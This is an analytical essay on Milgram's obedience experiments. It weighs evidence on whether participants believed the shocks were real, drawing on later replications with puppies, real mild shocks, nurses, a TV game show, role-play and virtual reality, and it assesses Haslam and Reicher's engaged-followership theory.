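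Milgram thought these answers were especially convincing because obedient participants could have excused themselves, and looked clever, by claiming to have known all along that the shocks were fake. Yet nearly half of them said they had fully believed the shocks were real, and only 3.8% said they had been certain there were no shocks.

However, only people who feel guilty are tempted to use the excuse of disbelief. One obedient participant, a welder whom Milgram called Bruno Batta, told the experimenter at the end how honoured he was to have helped. He wrote on his questionnaire that he had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks and that the experiment had not bothered him at all. His answer is believable because he had no motive to lie.

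Patten suggested that obedient participants might have had the opposite motive, to hide their disbelief for fear of spoiling an expensive experiment, much as in Orne's pact of ignorance. This would matter more in a face-to-face interview than on a form filled in at home after the series had ended. But Milgram could still have thrown out their data, and polite participants might not have wanted to tell him that his deception had failed. Nobody has measured how strong either motive was.

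Among the defiant participants, 62.5% said they had fully believed the shocks were real, compared with 47.9% of the obedient. Orne and Holland could argue that the obedient continued because they had more doubts. Milgram said it was unclear whether their disbelief was "a cause of their obedience or a consequence of it". A participant might have briefly thought that the learner was acting, given the thought no weight at the time, and become convinced of it only when he needed to explain his behavior.

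Milgram supported this with the behaviour of participants who denied that the shocks had been painful but refused to try a stronger one themselves. Their refusal is good evidence that they didn't think the machine was harmless, but weaker evidence that they thought the learner was getting shocks. They had all felt a real shock from the generator, so a participant could think that the learner wasn't being shocked and still not want a stronger shock himself.

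Defiant participants had reasons to adjust their memories too. A man who had stopped because he was bored or annoyed, or because something seemed odd, would look better if he said he had fully believed the learner was in pain. If both groups changed their answers to look better, the real gap in belief was smaller than 14.6 points, though we can't work out how much smaller from the table alone.

### What happens without the doubters

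Milgram then recalculated his results without the people who had not accepted the deception. In the condition where the teacher heard the learner protest through the wall, 62.5% of all participants had obeyed. The rate was 58% among those who chose either of the first two options and 60% among those who had fully believed the deception. He wrote that, across all the conditions, excluding the people who had not accepted it lowered the obedience rate slightly and left the differences between conditions intact.

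This is Milgram's strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on how many people believed. Even if Orne and Holland were right that many teachers saw through the deception, most of the teachers who reported full belief in this condition went to 450 volts. It does depend on accurate self-reports. If obedient participants hid their disbelief, some of the 60% are disbelievers, and if they falsely claimed disbelief, the true obedience rate among believers is higher. The argument also rests on one published condition. Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata had prepared a breakdown for each condition, but Milgram never published it.

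Milgram included every participant in his main results. He estimated that two to four people in each condition had not thought they were giving painful shocks, but refused to exclude them because removing people on vague criteria is an easy way to get the result one wants. This rule was reasonable, but his estimate looks low because the last two options in his table cover 13.8% of respondents, or between five and six people in a condition of 40.

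The participants who had doubts but thought the learner was probably getting shocks are harder to classify. Patten said they might have acted on their doubts. Pigden and Gillet reply that this would still be immoral obedience, and compare these participants to a secret policeman who thinks his prisoners are probably innocent but keeps interrogating them in the hope that they are guilty. Russell, drawing on work with his colleague Gregory, argues similarly that the wall kept teachers from knowing for certain that the learner was safe, so a teacher who continued was gambling with another man's welfare, however suspicious he was. Some suspicious participants saw this and stopped. One said that, whether or not the learner was a plant, "I was not going to take a chance".

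This defence supports a different finding from Milgram's, that people will risk someone else's safety because a scientist tells them to. How bad that is depends on how likely they thought the harm was. A teacher who was 90% sure of a hoax did something much less serious than one who was sure he was torturing a man. The defence also barely applies to a teacher who was sure that the shocks were painful but not dangerous.

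### What the belief question left out

The postal clerk who trusted that no harm would be allowed could honestly choose the first option, which covered pain but not danger. An obedient participant quoted by Russell told the staff afterwards that "you're not going to cause yourselves trouble by actually giving serious physical damage". But at least one participant feared he had killed the learner and later searched a newspaper's obituary column for his death. He could have given the same answer to the belief question as participants who trusted that no one would be seriously hurt.

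Milgram came close to conceding this in the same chapter. He listed as one difference between his laboratory and Nazi Germany that the experimenter told participants they would cause no permanent damage, while the Germans who took part in the killings knew they were destroying human life. He thought the comparison still held because the psychological process was the same, just as combustion is the same in a burning match and a forest fire. He argued that people who accept an authority respond more to their relationship with it than to what it tells them to do. He also rejected the objection that the experimenter had made the act seem legitimate, since a soldier's superiors do that too.

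The analogy assumes that the teachers had stopped judging the orders for themselves, which is the point in dispute. If they had, as Milgram's theory of the agentic state says, they might have obeyed a deadly order in the same way. If they were still judging the orders, and had decided that a Yale scientist would not let anyone come to serious harm, many of them would have stopped once the harm was undeniable. Evidence that they believed the pain was real is compatible with both explanations.

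### Rosenhan's interviews

Milgram's other evidence came from David Rosenhan, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, who repeated the experiment to get a baseline for his own studies. Rosenhan checked much more carefully whether participants had believed in it. An interviewer, presented as independent of the experiment, asked them for a detailed account of what had happened, then pressed them on whether they had believed it. If a participant claimed to have believed, the interviewer might ask, "You really mean you didn't catch on to the experiment?" Independent judges then decided who had thoroughly accepted the experiment as genuine. By Milgram's account, six in ten or slightly more had, and 85% of those obeyed to the end.

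This is close to the interview that Orne had recommended, and the result counts against the incredulity hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, the participants who had convinced sceptical judges should have been the least obedient, but they obeyed more often than Milgram's own participants. Milgram attributed the high rate to their younger age. He gave no rate for the people who failed the judges' test, so we can't tell whether doubt raised obedience further. He also didn't say whether the judges knew how far each participant had gone, which could have affected their decisions.

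Holland had also questioned his participants carefully, and three-quarters of them said they had not really believed the deception. The researchers' results may differ partly because they used different standards for belief. Rosenhan's judges required thorough acceptance, and the share of participants who met that standard is close to the 56.1% who chose "fully believed" on Milgram's form. Counting everyone else on Milgram's form as a disbeliever, including those who thought the learner was probably getting shocks, gives 43.9%. That is far below three-quarters, so a stricter standard can't explain Holland's result by itself.

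The researchers also asked about different things. Milgram asked only about the shocks, so a man who saw through the cover story but still believed the shocks were real could consistently answer no to Holland and yes to Milgram.

Persistent questioning can bring out hidden doubts, as Orne wanted. But a question like Rosenhan's also implies that a sharper person would have caught on, which may lead a participant to turn a vague unease into a suspicion. Most of Rosenhan's participants said they had believed the shocks were real despite this pressure, so their answers are more credible than the same answers on a postal form. Holland's participants may have been less willing to resist the pressure, or his questions may have made it easier to agree that they had been suspicious.

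Some of the difference may come from the experiments themselves rather than the questioning. Holland and Rosenhan each used their own actors and participants, and Holland's pilot sessions had failed to convince people. Milgram credited his learner, James McDonough, with "unerring natural talents". If Holland's learner was less convincing, Holland's participants could have disbelieved at the rate he reported while most of Milgram's believed.

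## Experiments with real victims, simulated victims and unannounced tests, 1966 to 2025

Holland and Rosenhan both questioned their participants after the session and got opposite answers. Other researchers changed the experiment itself so that participants had less to doubt. In some studies the victim received real shocks. In others the participants didn't know they were being studied, or knew from the start that the victim was not real.

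People inferred from the behaviour of Milgram's teachers that those who obeyed must have doubted the harm and those who trembled must have believed in it. The studies in this section can test both inferences, but they can't show what the teachers believed.

### A puppy

Charles Sheridan and Richard King suspected that Milgram's participants had played along because they realised the victim was acting, according to the Web Hoax Museum's *Shock the Puppy*. In 1972 they repeated the experiment with a puppy, which couldn't act. They told psychology students that the puppy was learning to tell a flickering light from a steady one, and that they had to shock it for its mistakes. The shocks were real, and the students could see and hear their effect, according to the blog post *would you* (2009). Later accounts usually report that 20 of the 26 students went to the end, made up of all 13 women and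 7 of the 13 men.

Of the 26 students told to shock a real puppy, 77% obeyed to the end, compared with 65% in Milgram's first published study. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 89%, so the result doesn't show that a real victim makes people more obedient. But the students could not doubt that the shocks reached the puppy and hurt it. If people obeyed Milgram only because they doubted the pain, most of these students should have refused.

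The obvious weakness of the study is that the victim was a puppy, not a person. Psychologists in 1972 regularly shocked animals, and psychology students would have known it, so some of them may have thought the puppy's pain was an ordinary part of research. They could also have trusted the experimenter not to let it die in front of them. The study is good evidence that obedience doesn't imply disbelief in the victim's pain, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone would obey an order to kill. *Laboratory aggression where the victim is a small dog* (Larsen, Ashlock and colleagues, 1974), in which 30 college students shocked a dog, has the same limitation.

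### Volunteers who shock each other

The psychologist Emilie Caspar uses human victims in her experiments and tells participants that the shocks are real. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues recruited pairs of female students who didn't know each other. One student, the "agent", pressed the keys, and the other, the "victim", had electrodes on her left hand. They sat face to face, and the agent could see the victim's hand twitch at each shock. Halfway through they swapped roles, so both felt the shocks.

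The agent earned 5p for every shock. In one round she decided on each of 60 trials whether to give one. In another, an experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do on each trial, ordering 30 shocks in all. Nobody withdrew or reported distress. Caspar and colleagues contrasted their experiment with Milgram's, in which they thought it was unclear whether participants believed they were causing severe pain or had some intuition that it was a simulation.

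The agents, however, were already willing to do most of what they were ordered to do. When free to choose, the 19 agents in the first experiment's shock group gave an average of 31 shocks in 60 trials, about as many as the experimenter ordered. In a second experiment, 20 agents chose to give about 19 on average. The victims had also agreed to the shocks and, unlike Milgram's learner, did not demand to be released.

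The experiment was mainly meant to measure how far people feel that they are the ones acting. Each key press set off a tone after a short delay, and the agent estimated the delay. People tend to judge it shorter when they act voluntarily than when someone else moves their finger. In the first experiment, the average estimate was 370 milliseconds under free choice and 437 under orders. In the second, agents rated their responsibility at 87% when they chose freely and 35% when they followed orders.

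This is better evidence for something like Milgram's agentic state than the dial on which his participants divided up responsibility, since few people would know how to fake a time estimate to excuse themselves. But coercion had much the same effect whether or not the agent gave a shock on that trial, and whether she was ordered to give shocks or, in a separate group, to take the other woman's money. The effect seems to come from following orders in general. If so, a teacher who thought the learner was acting could also have felt less responsible, so feeling less responsible would not show that he believed in the shocks.

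Caspar (2021) reported in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* that only 27 of the roughly 800 people she had tested had disobeyed her. Twenty-one refused to shock someone, three did the opposite of whatever she said, and three gave shocks when she had told them not to. This made disobedience hard to study, so she looked for conditions in which more people would refuse.

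She recruited 180 volunteers in 90 pairs. The agent now sat alone, heard the orders through headphones and watched the victim's hand on a screen. Caspar adjusted the shocks to each victim's pain threshold, raising the current step by step and asking whether it hurt and whether the person could cope with 100 such shocks. She ordered a shock on 64 trials out of 96, and ran six versions of the task with 30 volunteers in each:

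| Agent got a reason for the orders | Agent got €0.05 per shock | Agent also had a free-choice round | Agents who said they had disobeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 23 of 30 |
| No | No | Yes | 24 of 30 |
| No | Yes | No | 24 of 30 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 of 30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 16 of 30 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 13 of 30 |

On average, agents refused about 20% of the orders to shock when they had been given a reason and 43% when they had not. They refused 25% when shocks earned money and 45% when they didn't. Everyone knew the shocks were real, so differences in belief can't explain why one version had three times as many disobedient agents as another. Later work with real shocks also found much more disobedience than Caspar's first 800 volunteers showed. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study of military officer cadets, reports that every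 cadet refused to give a shock at least once.

Caspar asked the agents who had not disobeyed to explain why. Of 70 answers, 31 mentioned helping science, 31 mentioned respect for authority, and 17 said that the shocks did no lasting harm or were bearable. (Answers could count in more than one category.) One agent in the last group said they had agreed to inflict only what they would have been willing to undergo themselves. The agents in this group reasoned like the postal clerk, but they had felt the shocks and watched Caspar set the level, whereas he had to take the experimenter's word that the shocks were not dangerous.

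Almost all the volunteers knew about Milgram, which made some of them suspicious. Several said they had expected hidden aims and only realised that Caspar was telling the truth when she let them choose which role to play first, or when they started to feel the shocks. Milgram's teachers never sat in the learner's chair. They got a sample shock, which showed that the machine worked but not that the learner was connected to it.

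Caspar presents her method as one without cover stories. The shocks were real, but she misled participants about other things. She told them the orders would help to explain brain activity seen in another study, and she attached electrodes to the agents' fingers as though to record their muscles. The orders were recordings, with background noise added to make them sound live. None of this would have led anyone to doubt the victim's pain.

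So people will obey orders to cause pain when they know for certain that it is real. The pain in these studies was mild, and no ethics committee would allow Caspar to test whether people obey when they are equally certain that the victim is in danger.

### Nurses who did not know it was a test

Orne and Holland wanted experiments that participants would not recognise as experiments. The psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had already published one in 1966, a study of nurses on hospital wards. A man each nurse had never met telephoned her, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the overdose. The capsules were harmless, and an observer stopped the nurses before they reached the patient.

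Like Milgram's result, this one surprised people. Nurses who only read about the situation did not expect many nurses to comply, and neither did several of the investigators, according to an article from JoVE, which publishes teaching material about experiments.

According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose and assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. They trusted that no harm would be allowed, even though they didn't know they were in a study. Orne and Holland were right that such trust can lead people to obey an order that looks dangerous from outside. But they treated it as a special feature of experiments, and if nurses have it at work, an experiment that depends on it can still teach us something about hospitals. Orne and Holland compared the trusting volunteer to a patient who takes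 the pills his doctor prescribes, but Hofling's nurses show that this kind of trust can also put someone else at risk.

The study is less informative about people who know they are doing harm. The other half of the nurses had not noticed the overdose, so they did not think they were doing harm. No patient protested, and the researchers had invented the drug, so the label was the nurses' only information about it. The study also had only 22 participants.

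Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got the opposite result in 1977. They ordered nurses to give an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to each other before acting. Only 2 of 18 complied, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards.

One explanation is that nurses won't give a dose they know is dangerous, however much they respect doctors. This would support Orne and Holland, since it would mean that Hofling's nurses obeyed because they didn't recognise the danger. Another explanation is that an uneasy nurse finds it easier to refuse when a colleague agrees with her, and JoVE credits the result to the chance to discuss the order. Similarly, only 4 of Milgram's 40 participants went to 450 volts when two accomplices posing as fellow teachers refused to continue. Rank and Jacobson changed both the nurses' knowledge of the drug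 and their chance to discuss the order, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The two may also have worked together, because a nurse can ask a colleague whether a dose is safe.

### A television game show

The French psychologist Jean-Léon Beauvois and his colleagues replaced the scientist with a television presenter. They invited people to take part in the pilot of a quiz show, where each contestant questioned a man in a closed booth, who was an actor, and gave him stronger and stronger shocks for wrong answers, up to 460 volts. French television showed the results in a 2010 documentary, *Le Jeu de la mort* ("The Game of Death"), and the researchers published a paper in 2012. About four in five contestants went to the end in the standard version, but fewer than a third did when the presenter left the stage.

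One contestant said afterwards that they had been worried about the man but afraid of spoiling the programme. Someone sure it was a hoax would have had no reason to worry. But the contestant said this after learning the truth, in publicity for a documentary about television's power over people. The remark is weaker evidence than the answers to Milgram's belief question, which he at least put to everyone in the same words.

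Contestants would also have had good reasons to think that the man was safe. Broadcasters don't electrocute people in front of a studio audience, and someone would presumably have stopped the show if something had gone wrong. When the presenter left, the contestants may therefore have felt less pressure to go on, or they may have lost the person whose calm had reassured them. The same two interpretations are possible for the condition in which Milgram's experimenter left the room and gave orders by telephone.

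### Acting the experiment out

Don Mixon thought that this reassurance was the main thing to study, and that he could study it without deceiving anyone. In *Instead of Deception* (1972), he described asking people to play the teacher. They knew that the scene was make-believe, but he didn't tell them how it would end. Mixon then varied the script, looking for one version in which everyone would obey and another in which nobody would.

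With a script like Milgram's, some of the actors obeyed and some didn't. The actors went on as long as they had no good reason to think the experiment's safeguards had failed. When the script made it clear that the experimenter himself believed the learner was being seriously harmed, they all defied him.

Mixon's study is the most direct test of trust that no harm would be allowed, because he changed how clear the harm was but kept the order to continue. The result fits one of Milgram's own conditions, in which two experimenters disagreed at 150 volts about whether to go on. None of the 20 participants reached 450 volts. Milgram thought the disagreement had destroyed the experimenters' authority, but participants also learned from it that someone who understood the machine thought they should stop.

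An actor can refuse without letting down a real scientist, and he may play the teacher as a better man than he is himself. Milgram's Yale seniors had also underestimated how many people would obey. But many of Mixon's actors did obey when the script resembled Milgram's, and being in the scene with the experimenter in front of them gave them information that the seniors didn't have. Their unanimous defiance under a different script is therefore some evidence of what real participants would do, though not proof.

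In *Shock Treatment*, Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) had a director work with 14 professional actors to develop characters while withholding information about what was going to happen. Each actor then went through one of five versions of Milgram's experiment. How far they went corresponded closely to Milgram's averages for the same versions, though each version had only about three actors. The study supports Mixon's view that people who know the situation is staged can respond to the same cues as people who don't. That is also why people's responses can't show who believed the shocks were real.

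### A learner everyone knew was unreal

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater, Antley and colleagues did not tell participants to behave as if they believed the shocks were real, as role-players are supposed to. Their 34 volunteers, recruited at University College London, sat in a room with projection screens for walls and tested the memory of a computer-generated woman. Each time she got an answer wrong, they turned up the voltage on a machine and pressed a button. They all knew that she was not real and that there were no shocks.

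Twenty-three of them could see and hear the woman. She showed increasing discomfort, shouted that she wanted to stop, and slumped forward after the second-to-last of the 20 shocks. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start, then received her answers as text, without any protests.

All 11 people in the text group gave every shock. Of the 23 who could see the woman, 17 gave every shock, three stopped one shock before the end, and the rest stopped after 18, 16 and 9 shocks. When the researchers asked whether they had wanted to stop, 12 of the 23 said yes, compared with 1 of the 11. Average heart rate among those who could see her rose from 70 beats a minute before the test to 78 near the end. In the text group it rose at the start and then fell back. Measurements of sweating also showed more arousal among those who could see her, and the difference emerged during the later shocks.

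Some people behaved as if their actions mattered to her. When she stopped answering near the end, those who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. One called "Hello? Hello?" and told the experimenter that she wasn't answering. In the interviews, some volunteers said they had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

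Orne's comparison with a sad film explains only part of this. Slater and colleagues argue that their volunteers went further than a film audience, because people watching a film don't expect to change what happens in it. They suggest that the volunteers knew explicitly that nobody was suffering but had an implicit sense that they were causing distress. More simply, the volunteers may have treated the virtual woman politely, and repeated questions she didn't answer, as part of the memory test they had agreed to give, but politeness is a less convincing explanation for a faster heartbeat.

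There are other reasons for caution. The two groups differed in whether they saw and heard the woman and whether she protested, so we can't tell which difference caused the distress. Five of the 12 people who wanted to stop knew Milgram's experiments well, though Slater and colleagues found no significant effect of this. The experimenter also told anyone who hesitated that they could stop whenever they wanted. The researchers excluded one person who had stopped after five shocks, and another who had decided in advance to quit because she knew about Milgram.

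Even so, the study seriously weakens Milgram's argument from distress. People who were certain that no one was being hurt became stressed, giggled at the learner's protests as some of Milgram's teachers had, and in a few cases refused to go on. Caspar makes the same point in her 2021 paper. Distress still has some value as evidence, because the reactions were milder than in Milgram's laboratory: a rise of eight heartbeats a minute, compared with a businessman reduced to a stuttering wreck. But the virtual woman also protested less violently than Milgram's learner, and one volunteer said that he wasn't too upset because she didn't scream at him or writhe in her chair. We don't know how distressed people would become if a virtual learner behaved exactly like Milgram's.

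Stopping early does not prove that a participant believed the shocks were real. Six of Slater's 23 volunteers stopped although they had no real victim to protect. Some of Milgram's defiant participants could likewise have stopped because the screams were unpleasant, whatever they thought was causing them.

The virtual experiments also weaken the evidence from teachers who tried to help the learner by stressing the right answer. Two of Slater's volunteers admitted to doing this for a virtual woman. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) had 40 male students test a virtual man and recorded how loudly they read each word. The right answer appeared in capitals, which might make anyone read it louder, so the researchers also recorded 20 men reading the same words with no learner in the room.

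Students who had first written about the value of science stressed the right answer about 3.3 decibels more than the controls did. Those who had written about being a student stressed it about 1.9 decibels more, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers added the control group after the main experiment, and its members were about five years older on average, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. Six of the 40 students quit early.

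Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues concluded that Milgram's theory of the agentic state was wrong, because people who obey still pay attention to the victim and try to help him. Their inference about attention is reasonable, but it is less clear what the result shows about responsibility, since a student who knows that the victim is a computer image has no guilt to pass on to the experimenter.

Slater's result shows that people can stress the right answer without believing at all that the shocks are real. The false reports that some of Milgram's teachers gave by telephone are still good evidence of belief, because Slater's volunteers could help the virtual woman without deceiving anyone.

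## Engaged followership: obedience as commitment to the science, 2011 to 2016

Two social psychologists, Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher, had already turned against the agentic state on the strength of Milgram's own results. From 2011 on, they argued that the teachers listened to both the experimenter and the learner, and that those who carried on did so because they thought the science was worth it. They called this engaged followership. On their account, obedient teachers knew that they were hurting someone and thought they were right to do it. (Alexander Haslam is not the Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*, whose first name is Nick.)

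### Torn between two people

The theory grew out of research on social identity by Henri Tajfel and John Turner, who held that people think of themselves partly as members of groups, and that which group matters to them changes with the setting. Haslam and Reicher saw this in the BBC Prison Study, in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) reports that the men did not automatically take on their roles. The prisoners acted together only once they saw themselves as a group, and then they challenged the guards.

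Reicher and Haslam (2013), in *Towards a 'Science of Movement'*, apply the same idea to Milgram's laboratory. If a teacher thought of himself as a partner in a scientific project, the experimenter had the right to say what should happen, but if he thought of himself as an ordinary member of the public, the learner did. Most teachers felt both claims, which is why they sweated and argued. A teacher could find the experimenter cold and still identify with him in this sense, by wanting the research to succeed.

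Reicher and Haslam object that Milgram's theory leaves out the learner, since teachers who cared only about doing the experimenter's bidding should have been calm. This is a little unfair, because Milgram acknowledged that the learner's cries put teachers under strain. Haslam and colleagues make a better objection in *Shock Treatment*. Obedience ranged from 0% to 100% across Milgram's conditions, and they argue that differences in how much each condition encouraged teachers to hand over responsibility can't explain this range.

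They also point to the moments when people stopped. The psychologist Dominic Packer found in 2008 that defiant teachers were most likely to stop at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, and at 315, where by Reicher and Haslam's account he first declares that he is no longer part of the experiment. The learner had already complained of pain before 150 volts, but at that point he withdrew his consent, so these teachers seem to have been responding to his right to leave as well as to his pain. But Packer's finding concerns only the teachers who stopped. Those who went on may have heard the same demand and overruled it, or they may have taken it for acting.

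The three explanations of obedience lead to different expectations, though the first two entries in the last row are inferences:

| | Agentic state | Incredulity hypothesis | Engaged followership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did obedient teachers think they were hurting the learner? | Yes, but they held the experimenter responsible | As a rule, no | Yes, and they thought the purpose justified it |
| What upset them during the session? | Their conscience pulled against the hierarchy | The drama of the scene, or a doubt they could not settle | Two people with a claim on them wanted opposite things |
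| How would they feel later? | Ready to blame the experimenter, or troubled once they took the responsibility back | Unconcerned | Content, as long as they believed in the cause |

Distress during the session does little to separate the three, since each of them can accommodate it. Belief and later regret are more useful.

Reicher and Haslam think Milgram worked hard to win his teachers over to the cause. The experimenter told them that hardly anyone had studied the effect of punishment on human learning scientifically, and compared the shocks to a parent's spanking, which made them sound good for the learner. Milgram considered his young assistant Alan Elms for the part of the experimenter but decided he lacked authority. For the learner, he wanted someone "mild and submissive".

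An impressive shock machine might persuade a teacher that the research was important, that the shocks were real, or that competent people had built the machine and knew its limits. So although Milgram's care over the details is good evidence that he wanted teachers to continue, we can't infer from it which of these beliefs kept them going.

### Estimating identification from descriptions

Milgram never measured identification, so Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012), in *Working Toward the Experimenter*, asked other people to estimate it. The title echoes the historian Ian Kershaw, who described Nazi officials as "working towards the Führer" by doing what they thought he would want.

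According to Medical Xpress' *Social identification, not obedience, might motivate unspeakable acts* (2012), the raters were 32 academic social psychologists and 96 first-year psychology students who had not yet learned about Milgram's experiments. They heard a short description of his basic experiment and the details of 15 variants, then rated how far each variant would lead a teacher to identify with the experimenter and the scientific community, and how far with the learner and the general community. Reicher and colleagues then compared the ratings with the share of Milgram's participants who went to 450 volts.

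More people had obeyed in variants rated higher for encouraging identification with the experimenter, and fewer in those rated higher for encouraging identification with the learner. Both correlations were strong, and the difference between the two ratings predicted obedience better still. Some of the psychologists probably knew which variants had produced the most obedience and could have based their ratings on that. The students' ratings are more persuasive because the students did not know the results.

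A bigger weakness of the method is that the features that bring a teacher closer to the learner also make the learner more believable. If the learner sits in the same room, raters will expect the teacher to identify with him more. But the teacher can also see him jerk and hear him scream a few feet away, and has less reason to trust the experimenter's assurances. If Reicher and colleagues had asked their raters how convincing the learner would seem in each variant, or how safe, those ratings might have predicted obedience just as well. The study therefore can't distinguish engaged followership from the incredulity hypothesis.

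It also compares averages, so it doesn't show that the teachers who identified most with the experimenter were the ones who went to the end. Haslam and colleagues acknowledge in *Shock Treatment* that these were estimates made after the fact. When they restaged the experiment with 14 actors, they asked each actor afterwards how much he or she had identified with the experimenter and with the learner, and the answers predicted how far the actor had gone. This is more direct evidence for the theory, but an actor who has just gone to 450 volts may decide that he must have been on the experimenter's side, and 14 people is a very small sample.

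In *Meta-Milgram*, Nick Haslam and colleagues coded 21 of Milgram's conditions for features such as how close the learner sat and whether the experimenter was in the room. They found that features on the experimenter's side and the learner's side were about equally important, as one would expect if teachers were torn between two people. Other results fit the theory less well.

If teachers continued out of respect for science, moving the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport should have weakened their commitment. Haslam and Reicher cite the drop in obedience there as support. Obedience was 47.5% in Bridgeport, compared with 65% in the heart-trouble condition it repeated. But when Milgram repeated that condition at Yale with different actors, only 50% obeyed. Once Nick Haslam's group accounted for the other features of the conditions, they found no effect of the setting. This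 also removes evidence for Orne and Holland's view, since they had attributed the same drop to the office being less reassuring.

The experimenter's instructions mattered a great deal. In the three conditions where he left the shock level to the participants, 12 of 100 people reached 450 volts, compared with 49% in the other 18 conditions. When teachers worked alone and chose every level themselves, only 1 of 40 reached 450 volts. Someone eager to advance the science of punishment might have tried the upper half of the board on his own initiative, as Kershaw's officials would have done, but almost nobody did. Haslam and Reicher could fairly reply that the experimenter had not told these teachers that the research needed strong shocks. But then the teachers' commitment went no further than doing what the experimenter asked, which is hard to distinguish from obedience.

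### Four ways of saying "continue"

Haslam and Reicher argue that participants in the obedience experiments didn't obey orders. Of the experimenter's four prods, only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is plainly an order, and participants almost always refused it. One told the experimenter, "If this were Russia maybe, but not in America".

The psychologist Jerry Burger found the same pattern in a partial replication that asked nobody to go past 150 volts. After "Please continue", 64% of participants went on, compared with 46% after "The experiment requires that you continue", 10% after "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and none after the order.

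These figures exaggerate the failure of the order, because the experimenter always gave the prods in the same sequence. If 100 teachers balked and Burger's rates held, the first prod would get 64 of them to continue, the second about 17 and the third about 2. The 17 or so who then heard the order would already have refused three times, and they might have refused whatever the experimenter said next.

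To remove this problem, Haslam, Reicher and Birney (2014), in *Nothing by mere authority*, gave each participant only one of the four prods. They recruited 100 volunteers by email for an online study presented as research on word-image associations and the brain. Participants saw 30 photographs of groups, which became steadily more pleasant, from the Ku Klux Klan to a family out walking. For each photograph they had to choose one of five insulting words, such as "deceitful" or "cruel", which was easy at first but became increasingly unpleasant. After every choice the screen showed the prod, with one button to continue and another to stop.

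A separate group of 25 people had classified each prod as a request, a reference to the needs of science, an order or a justification. The results were:

| Prod | Called it an order | Called it a reference to science | Average last picture | Reached picture 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please continue | 4% | 4% | 21.7 | 6 of 25 |
| The experiment requires that you continue | 16% | 44% | 26.9 | 16 of 25 |
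| It is absolutely essential that you continue | 36% | 32% | 23.0 | 14 of 25 |
| You have no other choice, you must continue | 76% | 4% | 19.5 | 11 of 25 |

The appeal to the experiment worked best on both measures, and people who got the order stopped earliest on average. Haslam and colleagues concluded that "people do not naturally obey orders" and that they keep going because they identify with a cause.

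The numbers support a weaker conclusion. More people finished under the order than under the polite request. Finishing had practically no correlation with how much a prod resembled an order (0.05), and its correlation with the appeal to science was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. The order predicted stopping earlier, but only marginally.

The study also can't show that identification with science was what mattered, because people classed the same prods as references to science and as justifications. Participants may have wanted a reason to go on, and a reason unrelated to science might have worked as well. Haslam and colleagues reply that the justification was effective because it appealed to a shared scientific purpose, but none of their prods gave a different kind of reason. They also measured identification with the researchers, the project and psychology at the end,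 and found no significant differences between the groups. But only 68 people finished that questionnaire, and the groups lost different numbers of people, so this isn't strong evidence against the theory either.

Those who finished it rated their identification with psychological science at 5.41 on a seven-point scale, but their identification with the researchers at only 3.02. Haslam and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing between supporting someone as a representative of science and liking him as a person.

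The task had no victim, since participants were insulting photographs and no one was asking them to stop. It resembles Orne's experiment with the torn-up arithmetic more than it resembles Milgram's. Like Orne's, it shows that people will put up with an unpleasant task when they think it serves research, but it can't show that they'll hurt someone for that reason.

Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) later varied the appeal of the science in *Engaged followership and toxic science*. They told some people that a similar online task would advance neuroscience, and others that it would advance social science. They expected people to do more for neuroscience because it seems more scientific. People completed more trials for neuroscience in the first two studies but not in the third.

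The prods do show that bluntness didn't help the experimenter. Reicher and Haslam explain this by saying that an order sets him against the teacher, whereas a request or a reason treats the two as partners. But a polite request from the man in charge is still an instruction, and Milgram's theory doesn't require authority to be blunt. The fourth prod was also false, because teachers did have a choice. Several said so in reply, which may have reminded them that they could leave.

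A teacher who was sure that the learner was acting had little reason to balk, so most of those who needed a prod were presumably worried that they were hurting someone. When an appeal to the experiment persuaded them to continue, they did so despite that worry. The incredulity hypothesis does not easily explain why these teachers continued, unless they took the experimenter's insistence as a sign that no one was being hurt.

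### "Happy to have been of service"

Haslam and Reicher thought their best evidence was in Box 44 of Milgram's papers at Yale. The box holds the comments participants wrote on the questionnaire that included the belief question. According to Macquarie University, 659 of about 800 volunteers had given feedback. In *'Happy to have been of service'* (2015), Haslam, Reicher, Kathryn Millard and Rachel McDonald argued that previous writers had worried too much about whether participants were distressed and had missed how pleased they were.

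Forty-four percent were "very glad" to have taken part, and 64% said that the experiment had not bothered them at all since, according to The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*. One participant hoped that his efforts had been useful. Another, whose words gave the paper its title, was happy to have been of service and urged Milgram to continue the experiments "as long as good can come of them". But one-third said that taking part had bothered them, 7% quite a bit, and some described nightmares.

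The researchers coded the comments for engagement with the science, later distress and obedience. People who were more engaged with the science supported the experiments more and were less distressed afterwards, which fits what the theory predicts about regret. Haslam told Macquarie University that the main reason participants weren't distressed was that "they did not think they had done anything wrong".

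But the questionnaire came with Milgram's report on the deception, so participants knew by then that nobody had been shocked. That gave them a good reason not to feel guilty, whatever they had believed during the experiment and whatever had made them press the switches. Even a man who had obeyed out of fear of the experimenter would have been relieved. Milgram also told them in the report that obedience "may well be the crucial issue of our time" and that they had taken part in the first scientific efforts to understand it.

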